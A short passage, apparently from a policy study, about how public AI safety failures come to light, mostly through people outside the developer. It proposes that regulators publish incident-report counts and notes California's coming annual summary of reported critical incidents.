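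The study does establish that people outside the company exposed most of these public failures, and that the public record rarely shows whether the company was looking for them. Regulators could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports they receive and how the developer first learned of each incident. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it, but the threshold is so high that there may be very few to include.
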